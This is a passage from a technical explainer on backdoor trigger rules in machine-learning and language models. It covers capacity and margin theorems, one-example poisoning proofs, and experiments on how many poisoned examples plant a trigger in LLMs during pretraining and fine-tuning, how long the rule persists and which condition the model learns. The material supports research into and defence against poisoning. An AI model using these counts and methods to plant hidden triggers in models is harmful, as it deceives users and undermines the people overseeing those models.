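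Those isolated points are like entries in a lookup table, whereas one rule covers the whole region of triggered inputs in the pair example. Memorisation capacity counts both, so it does not measure memorisation in Feldman's sense. A model with spare capacity has room for a rule, a lookup table or both.

The theorem also gives a number of trigger examples that is always enough, which is of the order of

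$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{H}) + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the share of triggered inputs that may still get the wrong label, $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and the VC dimension is the largest number of points that $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way. The formula does not include the number of ordinary examples, which agrees with the near-constant number in the title of Souly and colleagues' paper. But for linear classifiers on 4,096 features, with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both 0.05 and a constant factor of one, it gives about 82,000 triggered examples, far more than a few dozen. The guarantee must hold for the worst classifier that fits the training set, and fine-tuning may well find a much better one.

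Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for a language model fine-tuned for a few hundred steps. Training may stop well before the model fits every example. Fine-tuning can also change the model's features, so it is not a search over classifiers on a fixed description of the input. Ordinary text sometimes contains the word "marigold", so the trigger direction is rarely empty. The model also outputs text rather than a label, but this matters less because only one token of the reply has to depend on the trigger. Still, a model with billions of weights almost certainly has spare capacity, so given the theorem, it is unsurprising that the model can fit a trigger rule.

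Limits on the weights can take the room away again. Let $\gamma$ be the largest margin with which a linear classifier can separate the ordinary data, meaning the distance from its boundary to the nearest point. Suppose the learner must give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side, using a weight vector $w$ no longer than $1/\gamma$. If it fits enough of both kinds of example, some input $x$ must score at most −1 without the trigger and at least 1 with it. The trigger $\eta$ must therefore raise the score by at least 2, so

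$$\|w\| \geq \frac{2}{\|\eta\|}.$$

A trigger no longer than $\gamma$ would need weights at least twice as long as allowed, so some training error must remain. In the pair example, the margin and the trigger both have length 1, so this learner could not fit the rule. Fine-tuning sets no fixed limit on the length of the weights, but taking only a few small steps also keeps them from moving far. A cue that changes the model's internal state a lot should therefore be easier to learn than one that changes it only slightly.

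### Error with and without the trigger

Capacity is about whether a classifier can hold the rule perfectly, while *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) bounds the errors of an imperfect classifier. In the paper's setting, each training example has a probability $\rho$ of becoming a trigger example, in which case a fixed vector $\eta$ is added to its input and its label is set to 0. The model estimates the probability that the label is 1, and its risk is the expected error of that estimate.

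If we measure error as an absolute difference, their upper bounds are

$$r_{\text{ordinary}} \leq \frac{r_{\text{mix}} + h}{1-\rho}, \qquad r_{\text{triggered}} \leq \frac{r_{\text{mix}} + h}{\rho}.$$

The term $r_{\text{mix}}$ is the model's risk on the mixed data, compared with the best possible predictor for that mixture. The term $h$ measures overlap. It is the larger of the two classes' probabilities that an ordinary input lies more than a quarter of the trigger's length from its class average, measured along the trigger's direction. The bounds assume that ordinary inputs become rarer with distance from their class average, and that the trigger is at least four times as long as the gap between the two averages along the trigger's direction.

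The overlap term is there because a model can't always tell a triggered input from an ordinary one. If both kinds occur in the same region of input space with different labels, the best prediction for the mixture is a compromise that is wrong for each of them. A longer trigger reduces this overlap by moving the triggered inputs to where ordinary ones are rare. Dividing by $\rho$ allows for the worst case, in which all the model's errors fall on the rare triggered inputs.

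Suppose 5 per cent of the examples have the trigger and $r_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.01. Suppose also that, along the trigger's direction, ordinary inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the class averages are equal. A trigger of length 8 then gives $h = 0.046$, so the bound is 0.058 on ordinary inputs and 1.1 on triggered ones. The second bound is useless because the error can't exceed 1. Doubling the trigger's length reduces $h$ to 0.00006, and the bounds fall to 0.011 and 0.20.

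Wang and colleagues also prove lower bounds, which show that the overlap itself raises the error and doesn't just loosen the upper bound. If ordinary inputs with label 1 are common in the same region as triggered inputs, the model can't reach low error on either kind, however much data it has.

For normally distributed data and a fixed $\rho$, they work out how long the trigger must be to succeed, meaning that both risks shrink as fast, up to a constant factor, as the risk of a model trained on clean data. The best direction for the trigger is the one in which ordinary inputs vary least. In that direction, the trigger succeeds if $\|\eta\|^2$ is above some multiple of $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and fails if it is below some smaller multiple. The logarithm appears because the clean risk falls as a power of $n$, while the tail of a normal distribution falls exponentially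 with the square of the distance from the mean. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles $\ln n$, so the required length grows by a factor of about 1.4.

If ordinary inputs do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds because there is no overlap. This was the case in the pair example, where $x_2$ was always zero. However, the theorem describes what happens as $n$ grows, and a model trained for a short time may need a much stronger trigger.

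In a simulation with 100 training points, an average of 20 per cent contained the trigger. Errors on triggered inputs were lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction in which the data varied least, and they fell as the trigger got longer. Wang and colleagues also used a square patch as the trigger on images from two standard datasets, and it worked better as it got brighter.

They extend the result about unused directions to generative models, which learn a distribution of outputs for each input, so in principle the result can still apply when the output is text instead of a label. Their experiment used a diffusion model that drew handwritten digits. They added a new class, "10", whose training pictures were sevens with a small square in the corner. The model learned to draw these and could still draw the ordinary digits.

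Other assumptions are harder to carry over to a language model. The analysis allows the input to be a network's internal representation but treats that representation as fixed, whereas fine-tuning changes it. The analysis assumes that the trigger adds the same vector to every input, but the effect of "marigold" on a model's internal state depends on the rest of the prompt. The theorem about normally distributed data also assumes that the model does about as well on the mixture as a clean model does on clean data, which may not be true after a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

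The bounds also become weak when trigger examples are rare. If one example in a thousand has the trigger, the factor $1/\rho$ is 1,000, and the bounds can't rule out complete failure on triggered inputs even when $r_{\text{mix}}$ is tiny. Wang and colleagues did not determine when a vanishing share of trigger examples is enough, but suggested that the answer depends on both the data and the learning algorithm.

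### One example, if it is large enough

*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single trigger example can be enough to add a trigger rule to a classifier. Earlier proofs for one example assumed that whoever adds it knows all the training data or its exact distribution. The new proof assumes only that they know the training method and a few general limits, such as the number of ordinary examples $n$ and the length $R$ of the longest.

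For linear classification, the learner minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\|f\|^2 + C\sum_{(x,y)} \max(0,\, 1 - y\, f \cdot x),$$

where $f$ is the weight vector and $C$ sets how much fitting the data counts against keeping the weights small. An example stops contributing to the gradient once its score is at least 1 on the correct side. The added example $x_p$ has label $+1$, a random direction and length $r$. In many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given input, so with high probability the cosine of the angle between $x_p$ and every ordinary example is below some small number $\tau$. The theorem requires

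$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right).$$

The proof compares opposing contributions to the gradient. Suppose training has reached the optimum but the score of the added example, $f \cdot x_p$, is still below 1. Take the component of the gradient along $x_p$, multiplied by $r$. The added example contributes $-Cr^2$. The ordinary examples can oppose it by at most $Cn\tau Rr$, and the penalty on the weights by less than 1. The total is therefore less than

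$$1 + Cn\tau Rr - Cr^2,$$

which is negative when $r$ exceeds the bound. But the gradient at an optimum is zero, so this is a contradiction, and the score must be at least 1. If ordinary scores never go below $-B$, adding $B$ copies of $x_p$ to any input raises its score to at least zero, and the classifier gives it the trained label.

The single example must be longer when there are more ordinary examples. With 1,000 ordinary examples in 4,096 dimensions, $R = C = 1$ and a 95 per cent chance that the angles are small enough, $\tau$ is about 0.063 and $r$ must exceed 63. With 100,000 ordinary examples, $r$ must exceed about 7,800. If no ordinary example has a component in the single example's direction, $\tau$ is zero and the required length drops to $1/\sqrt{C}$, which is 1 here and doesn't depend on $n$.

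An unused direction also guarantees that the added example doesn't change the optimal answers on ordinary inputs. We can split $f$ into a part along the unused direction and a part at right angles to it. The added example's score depends only on the first part, and ordinary scores depend only on the second. The squared length of $f$ is the sum of the two parts' squared lengths, so the objective splits into two separate problems, and the added example affects only the first. Peinemann and colleagues checked this by adding a column of zeros to real datasets. On 100 test inputs, the predictions of models trained with and without the added example were identical to two decimal places.

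They also trained linear classifiers and small neural networks on ordinary benchmark data. One added example was enough for the trigger to change every test prediction to the trained label. This example was often much shorter than the theorem requires. For a spam dataset and a set of small photographs, it was no longer than the longest ordinary input, although the trigger added to the photographs at test time was about four times that length. Accuracy on ordinary inputs fell slightly in some cases.

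The theorem for neural networks covers ReLU networks, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It requires very wide layers, no constant terms, and weights that stay near their random starting values. Under these conditions each layer roughly preserves the angles between inputs, up to a known shift, so Peinemann and colleagues can bound how far the ordinary examples oppose the added one at every layer. Training long enough then raises the output on the added example close to its label. At test time the proof uses the fact that, without constant terms, scaling the input scales the output:

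$$f(x + \alpha x_p) = \alpha\, f\!\left(x_p + \frac{x}{\alpha}\right).$$

For large $\alpha$ the network is responding to something very close to $x_p$ itself, and the original input hardly matters.

These results don't directly apply to a trigger word in a prompt. Prompts consist of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so nobody can insert "marigold" at 63 times its usual strength, and language models also rescale their internal activations at each layer. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights instead of random ones. The linear theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum, and the network theorem shows only that the model will eventually learn the example. The proof shows that one example can outweigh thousands if its size is unlimited, but not how many examples of normal size are needed.

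### Many rules fit the same room

The unused direction explains why a model can learn a trigger rule and otherwise behave as before. If a feature is absent from ordinary inputs, training can change its weight without affecting how the model handles those inputs. In a language model the feature need only be rare, but the interference grows with how often the feature appears in ordinary prompts.

But the theorems don't determine which unused direction the model will use. Suppose we extend the pair example so that every trigger example has two new features, the word "marigold" and the concept of a garden flower, and no ordinary example has either. Their weights can be 6 and 0, 0 and 6, or 3 and 3. All three give the same scores to every training example and to every new prompt that has both features.

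The three pairs of weights give different results on a prompt about tulips, which has only the flower feature. If the prompt's correct label is $-1$, $x_1$ is between −3 and −1. With weights of 6 and 0, the prompt keeps its correct label. With 0 and 6, it gets the trained label. With 3 and 3, its score is between 0 and 2, so it also gets the trained label, but by a smaller margin than a marigold prompt. A penalty on squared weights favours the even split, because its squared weights sum to 18, compared with 36 for either of the other pairs. Gradient descent from zero also moves the two weights equally, as it did with the common and trigger weights in the toy model. If the two features differ in strength, the stronger one gets more of the weight.

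A language model's features are not specified in advance like this, so we can't work out the split before training. The theorems also don't give a number of training steps, so we have to determine both the speed of learning and the choice of condition by experiment.

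## Experiments on how many examples are needed and how long the rule lasts

The worst-case theorem gave a figure of about 82,000 triggered examples, while the toy model learned the rule from twenty. Neither figure is a forecast for a real language model, so researchers have to find the number by experiment. They mix a chosen number of triggered examples into ordinary training data, train a model on the mixture and measure the trigger rate. They then repeat this, varying the number of triggered examples and the amount of ordinary data.

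### 250 documents among billions of tokens

Earlier studies of pretraining, the first stage of training, on a very large body of text, set the number of trigger examples as a percentage of the data. If that percentage determines whether a model learns the rule, a model trained on twenty times as much text needs twenty times as many trigger examples. Souly and colleagues tested this by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest.

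The model was trained to respond to a trigger with gibberish. Each trigger document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, followed by a short keyword as the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from the vocabulary. The gibberish differed between documents, so there was no fixed reply to learn. The only pattern the documents shared was that almost any token could follow the keyword.

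Souly and colleagues tested the models by having them continue 300 new text excerpts, with and without the keyword, and comparing the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. Text with a perplexity of 50 is about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. The researchers counted the rule as learned if the keyword raised perplexity by more than 50.

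The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 trigger documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Models of all four sizes learned the rule from 250 documents, but none learned it from 100. With 250 documents, the keyword raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest's.

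In the main comparison, the larger models were also trained on more text, so they might have learned faster from each example and cancelled out the dilution by ordinary text. The runs with half and double the text help to separate the two effects. Anthropic, the AI company that carried out the study with the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that the 600-million-parameter model's perplexity rose after roughly 150 to 250 trigger documents at all three dataset sizes, even though the largest dataset held four times as much text as the smallest. The 2-billion-parameter model needed 100 to 200, again at all three sizes, and the two largest models needed 100 to 125. So the amount of ordinary text made little difference, and larger models may need slightly fewer trigger documents.

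The timing within each run supports this. In the runs with 500 trigger documents, all four models started to change about a quarter of the way through training, after seeing about 125 of them. With 250 documents, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models changed a little after halfway, at around 140 to 150. The runs with 100 documents therefore ended just before the rule would have appeared. Those documents may still have had an effect that was not yet visible in what the models wrote.

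### Fifty to ninety examples in fine-tuning

The fine-tuning experiment with a harmless reply is closer to the marigold case. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German. The ordinary examples were English questions with English answers. For each trigger example, they added three Latin-looking words to the end of the question and replaced the answer with a German translation. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the translations itself, so that the German would be close to what it would produce anyway. Training used one example at a time and never repeated any.

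Souly and colleagues used datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. With all three, the trigger rate passed 80 per cent somewhere between 50 and 90 trigger examples. Ninety examples make up 9 per cent of the smallest dataset and 0.09 per cent of the largest. The range is rough because they ran most settings only once or twice. They did extra runs around 30 to 60 trigger examples, where the results varied most. Dataset size had a similarly weak effect when the trained reply was harmful.

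To summarise the German results, they searched by computer for a short formula that fits the measured rates. For $b$ trigger examples in a dataset of $n$, it gives

$$\text{trigger rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\,b}}.$$

With no trigger examples the exponent is 1 and the rate is $2/n$, which is close to zero. Every additional trigger example multiplies the exponent by 0.9, which brings the rate closer to 1. To find the number of examples that gives a rate of 80 per cent, we take logarithms:

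$$0.9^{\,b}\,\ln\frac{n}{2} = \ln\frac{1}{0.8} = 0.223, \qquad b = \frac{\ln\big(\ln(n/2)\,/\,0.223\big)}{\ln(1/0.9)}.$$

For $n = 1{,}000$, $\ln(n/2)$ is 6.21 and $b$ is about 32. For $n = 10{,}000$, $b$ is 35, and for $n = 100{,}000$, it is 37. A hundredfold increase in the dataset adds only five examples, because the required number grows with the logarithm of $\ln(n/2)$.

However, the measured range was 50 to 90 examples. The formula already gives 97 per cent at 50 trigger examples among 1,000, so it underestimates how many are needed. Rounding may partly explain the error, since the published constant has only one decimal place and small changes to it greatly affect the result. With 0.94 in place of 0.9, the formula gives 54 examples for the smallest dataset and 63 for the largest, both within the measured range. Souly and colleagues warn that many formulas fit about equally well, and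 that adding or removing a few data points can produce a different one. The formula summarises fairly well how little $n$ matters, but it is not a reliable way to choose the number of examples.

### Learning rate and batches

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, had a much larger effect than the amount of ordinary data. Souly and colleagues varied the fine-tuning service's learning-rate multiplier while keeping the total at 1,000 examples. The trigger rate passed 80 per cent with 20 trigger examples when the multiplier was 16, but took 90 when it was 1. The main experiment used a multiplier of 2, so its figure of 50 to 90 examples depends on that setting as well as on the model.

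As expected, a lower learning rate required more examples, because smaller steps need more of them to cover the same distance. Dividing the learning rate by 16 multiplied the number of examples needed by four and a half. If distance were all that mattered, the number would have risen about 16 times, from 20 to 320. It is hard to say why the increase was smaller, because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models. Very large steps may partly undo each other, or a rule may need a certain variety of examples whatever the step size.

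The service processed one example at a time, so every trigger example in this experiment was also one gradient step. Larger batches are needed to separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the number of steps. Souly and colleagues used batches of 1,024 documents to resume training from the halfway point of Pythia 6.9B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its pretraining. To make each trigger document, they inserted the trigger phrase at a random place in an ordinary text and translated the next 300 tokens into German. Trigger documents made up 10, 25 or 50 per cent of each batch that contained them, and these batches were used at every step, every second step or every fifth step.

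At a given density, the trigger rate depended on how many trigger documents the model had been trained on, regardless of how many ordinary batches came in between. Denser batches required more trigger documents to reach the same rate, but slightly fewer steps. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on trigger documents, and that putting more of them in one batch doesn't add steps.

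In the most extreme version, whole batches consisted of trigger documents, and four of them were enough for a high trigger rate. That is only four steps, but 4,096 documents. Four batches also sufficed at three different points in pretraining, after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 ordinary batches. The formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to the Pythia results does not contain the dataset size at all:

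$$\text{trigger rate} = 0.0047^{\,0.37^{\,b}}.$$

The paper defines $b$ as the number of trigger examples, but the formula only makes sense here if $b$ counts batches made up entirely of trigger examples. The formula then gives 14 per cent after one batch, 48 after two, 76 after three and 90 after four.

Adam could explain why dense batches partly waste their trigger examples. It rescales each weight's step, so a batch with five times as many trigger examples moves the weights less than five times as far. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation. Plain gradient descent would not have this effect. In the toy model, if we ignore the contrast examples, twenty trigger examples in one batch raise the score of a new triggered prompt by 7.99. Split into two batches of ten, they raise it by only 7.81, because the errors are already smaller by the second batch.

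If it is right, batch size matters in the marigold case too. Putting all fifty examples in one batch would cut three epochs from fifteen steps to three, and at the same learning rate this might well fail to teach the rule.

### Earlier counts and learning curves from image models

The near-constant count has a precedent in image models. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, studied models trained to give each picture and its caption similar internal representations. Their trigger was a checkerboard patch covering less than 1 per cent of the picture. They paired patched pictures with captions about one chosen subject, such as basketball, so that the model would learn to treat any patched picture as showing that subject. They measured the rule's strength by comparing how similarly the model represents two patched pictures with how similarly it represents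 two ordinary ones.

With 300 patched pictures, the rule was about equally strong whether the training set had 50,000 pictures or 3 million. With 75, it was just as strong in training sets of up to a million pictures but weaker at two and three million. So a constant number of trigger examples works only up to a point, because ordinary data can still dilute the rule when that number is close to the minimum. These counts also leave out repetition. Training ran for 30 epochs, so the model saw the 75 patched pictures a total of 2,250 times.

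Carlini and Terzis also varied where the patch appeared. With 75 pictures, the model learned a rule if the patch was always in the same corner, but learned almost nothing if the patch was in random places. Above about 300 pictures, random placement gave a much stronger rule than fixed placement, and the rule worked wherever the patch was. The more general condition took more examples to learn, so the number of examples needed for a trigger varies even within one model and one dataset.

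Model size also mattered here. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the rule, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million always did.

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, took a different approach to measuring speed. They kept the trigger examples fixed and gradually increased how much these counted in training. The learner minimises

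$$L_{\text{ordinary}}(w) + \beta\, L_{\text{trigger}}(w) + \lambda \|w\|^2,$$

where $\beta$ goes from 0, at which the trigger examples have no effect, to 1, at which they count fully. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Plotting the loss on new triggered images against $\beta$ gives a learning curve, and a curve that falls steeply near $\beta = 0$ belongs to a model that picks up the rule easily.

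The curves fell faster when the share of trigger examples was larger, the trigger was bigger or more visible, or the penalty on the weights was smaller. With a strong enough penalty, some classifiers still sorted ordinary images well but did not learn the trigger. This fits the earlier bound, in which a rule that depends on a small trigger needs large weights. Cinà and colleagues also saw the weights of their linear classifiers grow as the classifiers learned the trigger.

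They also fine-tuned two standard image networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on photographs in ten classes. After 10 epochs with 5 per cent trigger examples, ResNet18 gave the trained label to 42 per cent of new triggered images and ResNet50 to 72 per cent. Training for 50 epochs raised these figures to 53 and 81 per cent. Tripling the share of trigger examples to 15 per cent raised them further, to 88 and 94 per cent, after only 10 epochs. Because the dataset stayed the same size, this also tripled the number of trigger examples, so these experiments can't show whether the percentage or the number caused the increase. The later studies set out to separate the two effects.

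### How the rule fades

Ordinary training weakens a learned trigger rule slowly. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on five batches made up entirely of trigger examples near the end of its pretraining, then continued with ordinary text. The trigger rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. On such a curve, the rate falls about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

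In longer runs, with at least 1,700 further steps of training on ordinary text, every rule started with a trigger rate near 100 per cent, but how fast it faded depended on how the trigger documents had been mixed in. One rule faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about which kind makes a rule last longest. Their results do show that two models with the same trigger rate can differ in how well the rule survives further training.

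A different kind of training weakened the rule much faster. Souly and colleagues took two of the GPT-3.5-turbo models that had learned to switch to German, one from 90 trigger examples and the other from 180, and fine-tuned them further on German questions without the trigger, paired with English answers. They report that 50 to 100 of these examples caused a large drop in the trigger rate, and that 100 or more brought it below 30 per cent, though not to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the rate almost to zero, whether or not the model had first been fine-tuned on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

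The two kinds of training probably differ so much because the likelihood gradient pushes hardest against wrong tokens to which the model gives a high probability. On English text without the trigger, the model hardly ever switches to German. If it gives German a probability of 0.1 per cent, the push against German is 0.001. But the model would normally answer a German question in German. If the probability of that is 95 per cent, the push is 0.95, or 950 times as strong, and some of it changes weights that the trigger rule also uses.

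On this account, the same remedy would not work for the marigold rule. That remedy needs prompts that get the trained reply without the trigger, and "The harbour is closed." is not a likely answer to any ordinary question. Removing the rule quickly would take examples that pair prompts containing "marigold" with ordinary replies.

The further training may have weakened the link between the trigger and German, or it may have left the link in place but added a stronger general habit of answering in English. Either change would lower the trigger rate. Counting how many new trigger examples it takes to restore the German rule could help tell them apart, since the model should need fewer if the link is still in place.

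### When more ordinary examples strengthen the rule

In all these experiments, ordinary data either made little difference or weakened the rule. However, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which the rule appears only when there is enough ordinary data.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment used indirect trigger examples. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Earlier work had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such data if it started out identical to the model that wrote the data, an effect called subliminal learning. The researchers fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists and then asked it general questions. It never answered in German, with or without the name Michael. After they added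 100,000 lists to the training data that the original model had written for users with other names or no name, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Adding data also adds training steps, so they trained another model on the 5,000 Michael lists alone, for as many steps as the model trained on the largest mixture. It gave no German answers. Training on twenty times as many Michael lists, still without the others, produced German answers at most 4 per cent of the time. When they kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the proportion of Michael lists, the German rate peaked at 59 per cent with 30 per cent Michael lists and was zero at the lowest and highest proportions tested.

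They explain this with a small regression model, in which the trait can attach to the task (continuing a list of numbers) or to the trigger (the name). The Michael lists always have both. The test questions have the name but not the task, so the model answers them in German only as far as the trait is attached to the name. If $n_p$ is the number of trigger examples and $n_c$ the number of ordinary ones, the share of the trait that appears on a test question with the name is

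$$\frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}.$$

The constant $a$ measures how strongly training resists a change to the effect of the task, and $c$ measures the same for the name. The similarity of the ordinary examples to the trigger examples is $q$, which ranges from 0 to 1. Clarke and colleagues assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the format of the task is a much stronger feature of the input than one name. A small change in the weight on the task therefore produces most of the trait, and the name contributes little.

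With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the formula gives 3 per cent for 5,000 trigger examples alone. Adding 5,000 closely matched ordinary examples raises this to 63 per cent, and adding 100,000 raises it to 76. Ordinary examples have the task without the trait, so they rule out the task as the trait's source. If $q = 0$, no number of them would rule it out. This matches the experiment, where the German rate was zero when general instructions replaced the ordinary number lists. The formula fits the shape of the results better than the details. For a dataset of 30,000, it puts the peak at about half trigger examples, but the measured peak was at 30 per cent. It also can't explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, another small open model, learned the rule from 50,000 or more trigger examples with no ordinary ones.

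With 100,000 ordinary lists, Qwen3-8B still needed a minimum of about 500 Michael lists, several times more than the 50 to 90 examples with actual German answers that GPT-3.5-turbo needed. The rule also weakened again when the data was so diluted that the average batch contained fewer than one trigger example.

Clarke and colleagues also found the effect with bird names, so it does not depend on hidden traits in lists of numbers. Each training example asked for the name of a bird, and the reply was an American bird name from a book of 1838. The name was out of date if the request began with "Michael" and still in use if it began with another name. They then asked the models general questions and counted the answers written as if in the nineteenth century. With only the 600 trigger examples, at most 10 per cent of the answers to Michael were in this style. When they added 20,000 current bird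 names, the rate rose to 72 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 77 per cent in Gemma. The language model used as a judge marked the answers leniently, so the increase is more reliable than the percentages themselves. When they cut the trigger examples to 100 and kept the total the same, Gemma's rate was only 8 per cent.

These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues because the two groups used different kinds of test prompts. Souly and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on the same kind of question as in training, where a rule tied to the task and a rule tied to the trigger phrase both produce German. Clarke and colleagues used a different kind of prompt, where only a rule tied to the name produces German.

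Whether the models learned the rule also depended on the optimiser. With plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, a common variant of Adam, Gemma never learned to answer Michael in German. In the bird experiment, Qwen3-8B did learn the old-fashioned style with plain gradient descent, but used it regardless of the name. The adapter's rank did not affect whether Gemma learned the German rule, which it did at every rank from 1 to 64.

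### The same trigger rate from different conditions

These counts, like any trigger rate, are not enough to identify which condition the model has learned. The few additional tests in the studies rule out only some of the possibilities.

Souly and colleagues tested whether Pythia switched to German without the trigger (leakage) or after a similar-looking phrase. When they mixed trigger documents with ordinary ones, it kept writing English in both tests. After training on batches of only trigger documents, it still wrote English without the trigger but sometimes switched to German after the similar phrase. Even these batches could teach it to write English without the trigger, because each document was English up to the trigger and pretraining counts the loss on every token. But the documents contained nothing to distinguish the trigger from similar phrases.

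During the ordinary training that followed, Pythia soon stopped responding to the similar phrase, while its response to the real trigger faded slowly. A general weakening of the response could produce this pattern, even if the condition didn't become more exact. Suppose that a prompt starts at a score of −7, that the trigger adds 10 and that the similar phrase adds 7. The model then switches to German 95 per cent of the time after the trigger and 50 per cent after the similar phrase. If further training reduces both effects by a fifth, the rates become 73 and 20 per cent. The response to the similar phrase has dropped by more than half, but the phrase still has 70 per cent of the trigger's effect on the score, as it did before.

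In the tests by Clarke and colleagues, the models did not respond to names other than "Michael", including two that never appeared in training, so the condition was narrower than "any name". But the control prompts in the German and bird experiments did not include similar strings, such as "Michelle" or "Mike", so those experiments do not show whether such strings would also trigger the behaviour.

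Their experiment with handwritten digits is the clearest example of how two conditions can be missed when only one trigger rate is reported. They took a small network that could already read all ten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without that patch. Half of these had a white patch in the bottom left corner instead, so that the network could not simply respond to any white patch.

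Clarke and colleagues then put the patch on new pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the network called 9.8 per cent of them a 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data, this rose to 60.5 per cent. Adding 9,000 more pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent. The original network had mostly learned to answer 7 for a patched digit from 0 to 4, while the one trained with extra pictures of 0 to 4 had come much closer to answering 7 for any patched digit. Both had learned from the same 500 trigger examples. Both also answered 7 for almost all patched digits from 0 to 4, so measuring the trigger rate on those digits alone could not have revealed the difference.

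## Experiments on what condition the model has learned

Training examples for a trigger rule usually contain either the whole trigger or none of it. If the trigger has four parts, such as a preposition, a name, a number and a section reference, there are 16 ways to include or omit them, and the examples cover only two. A model that responds to any one part fits these examples as well as a model that needs all four.

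Researchers can find the condition by altering the trigger and checking whether the model still gives the trained reply. If it does so when one part is missing, the condition doesn't require that part. If one part alone produces the reply, that part is sufficient. Researchers can also reorder the words, change the capitalisation or substitute a similar word. These changes often make the reply less frequent without eliminating it, so researchers need to compare each result with the rates for both the full trigger and unrelated prompts.

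### A citation and two labels

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, a preprint by a single author, ran a detailed test of this kind. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, to sort prompts into two classes, which we can call A and B. The training set had 546 ordinary examples. To make a trigger example, Lelle took a prompt with label A, put "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of it and changed the label to B. (RFCs are numbered documents, many of which define internet standards.)

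The original prompt stayed in the training set with label A, so each trigger example had a contrast example that differed only in the prefix and the label. A lookup table based on the rest of the text couldn't fit both, so the model had to use the prefix in some way.

Every training run had 200 steps of 16 examples each. With 25 trigger examples, this is about 5.6 passes through the data, so the model trained on triggered prompts about 140 times. Lelle then put the prefix in front of 60 new prompts from class A and counted how many the model labelled B. The table gives this trigger rate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and for a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

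| Trigger examples | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 6% |
| 5 | 0% | 26% |
| 7 | not tested | 66% |
| 10 | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% |

The figures for 15 and 20 examples in the smaller model, and for 3 to 15 in the larger one, are averages of three runs. The others come from single runs.

Without any trigger examples, the smaller model gave label B to 2 per cent of these prompts, and ten examples had no visible effect. The rate rose from 31 per cent at 15 examples to over 90 per cent at 23. A steady change in the model's score could produce this sudden rise, because the probability of label B changes fastest in the middle of the range. As the score goes from −4 to −1, +1 and +4, the probability goes from 2 per cent to 27, 73 and 98.

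In that range, runs with the same number of examples gave quite different results. With 22 examples, the standard deviation across three runs was 22 percentage points, and the average of 69 per cent was lower than with 21 examples. Lelle attributes the variation to the choice of prompts for the trigger examples. But the random seed that picked the prompts also set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data, so any of these could be responsible.

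The larger model passed 90 per cent at 15 examples, and the smaller one at 23. This agrees with weak evidence from Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs that larger models need slightly fewer examples. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95 to 98 per cent in both models.

The adapter's rank also mattered. With 25 trigger examples, rank-8 adapters for the smaller model averaged 53 per cent over three runs, while adapters of rank 16 and 32 reached 100 per cent. Lelle concludes that a low rank limits the adapter's capacity to learn the rule. However, a rank-8 adapter for this model has about 9 million weights, which should be ample for a rule about one prefix, and Clarke and colleagues found that Gemma learned its German rule at every rank from 1 to 64. Training the rank-8 adapters for longer would show whether they lacked capacity or learned more slowly.

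### "RFC" in one model, "per" in another

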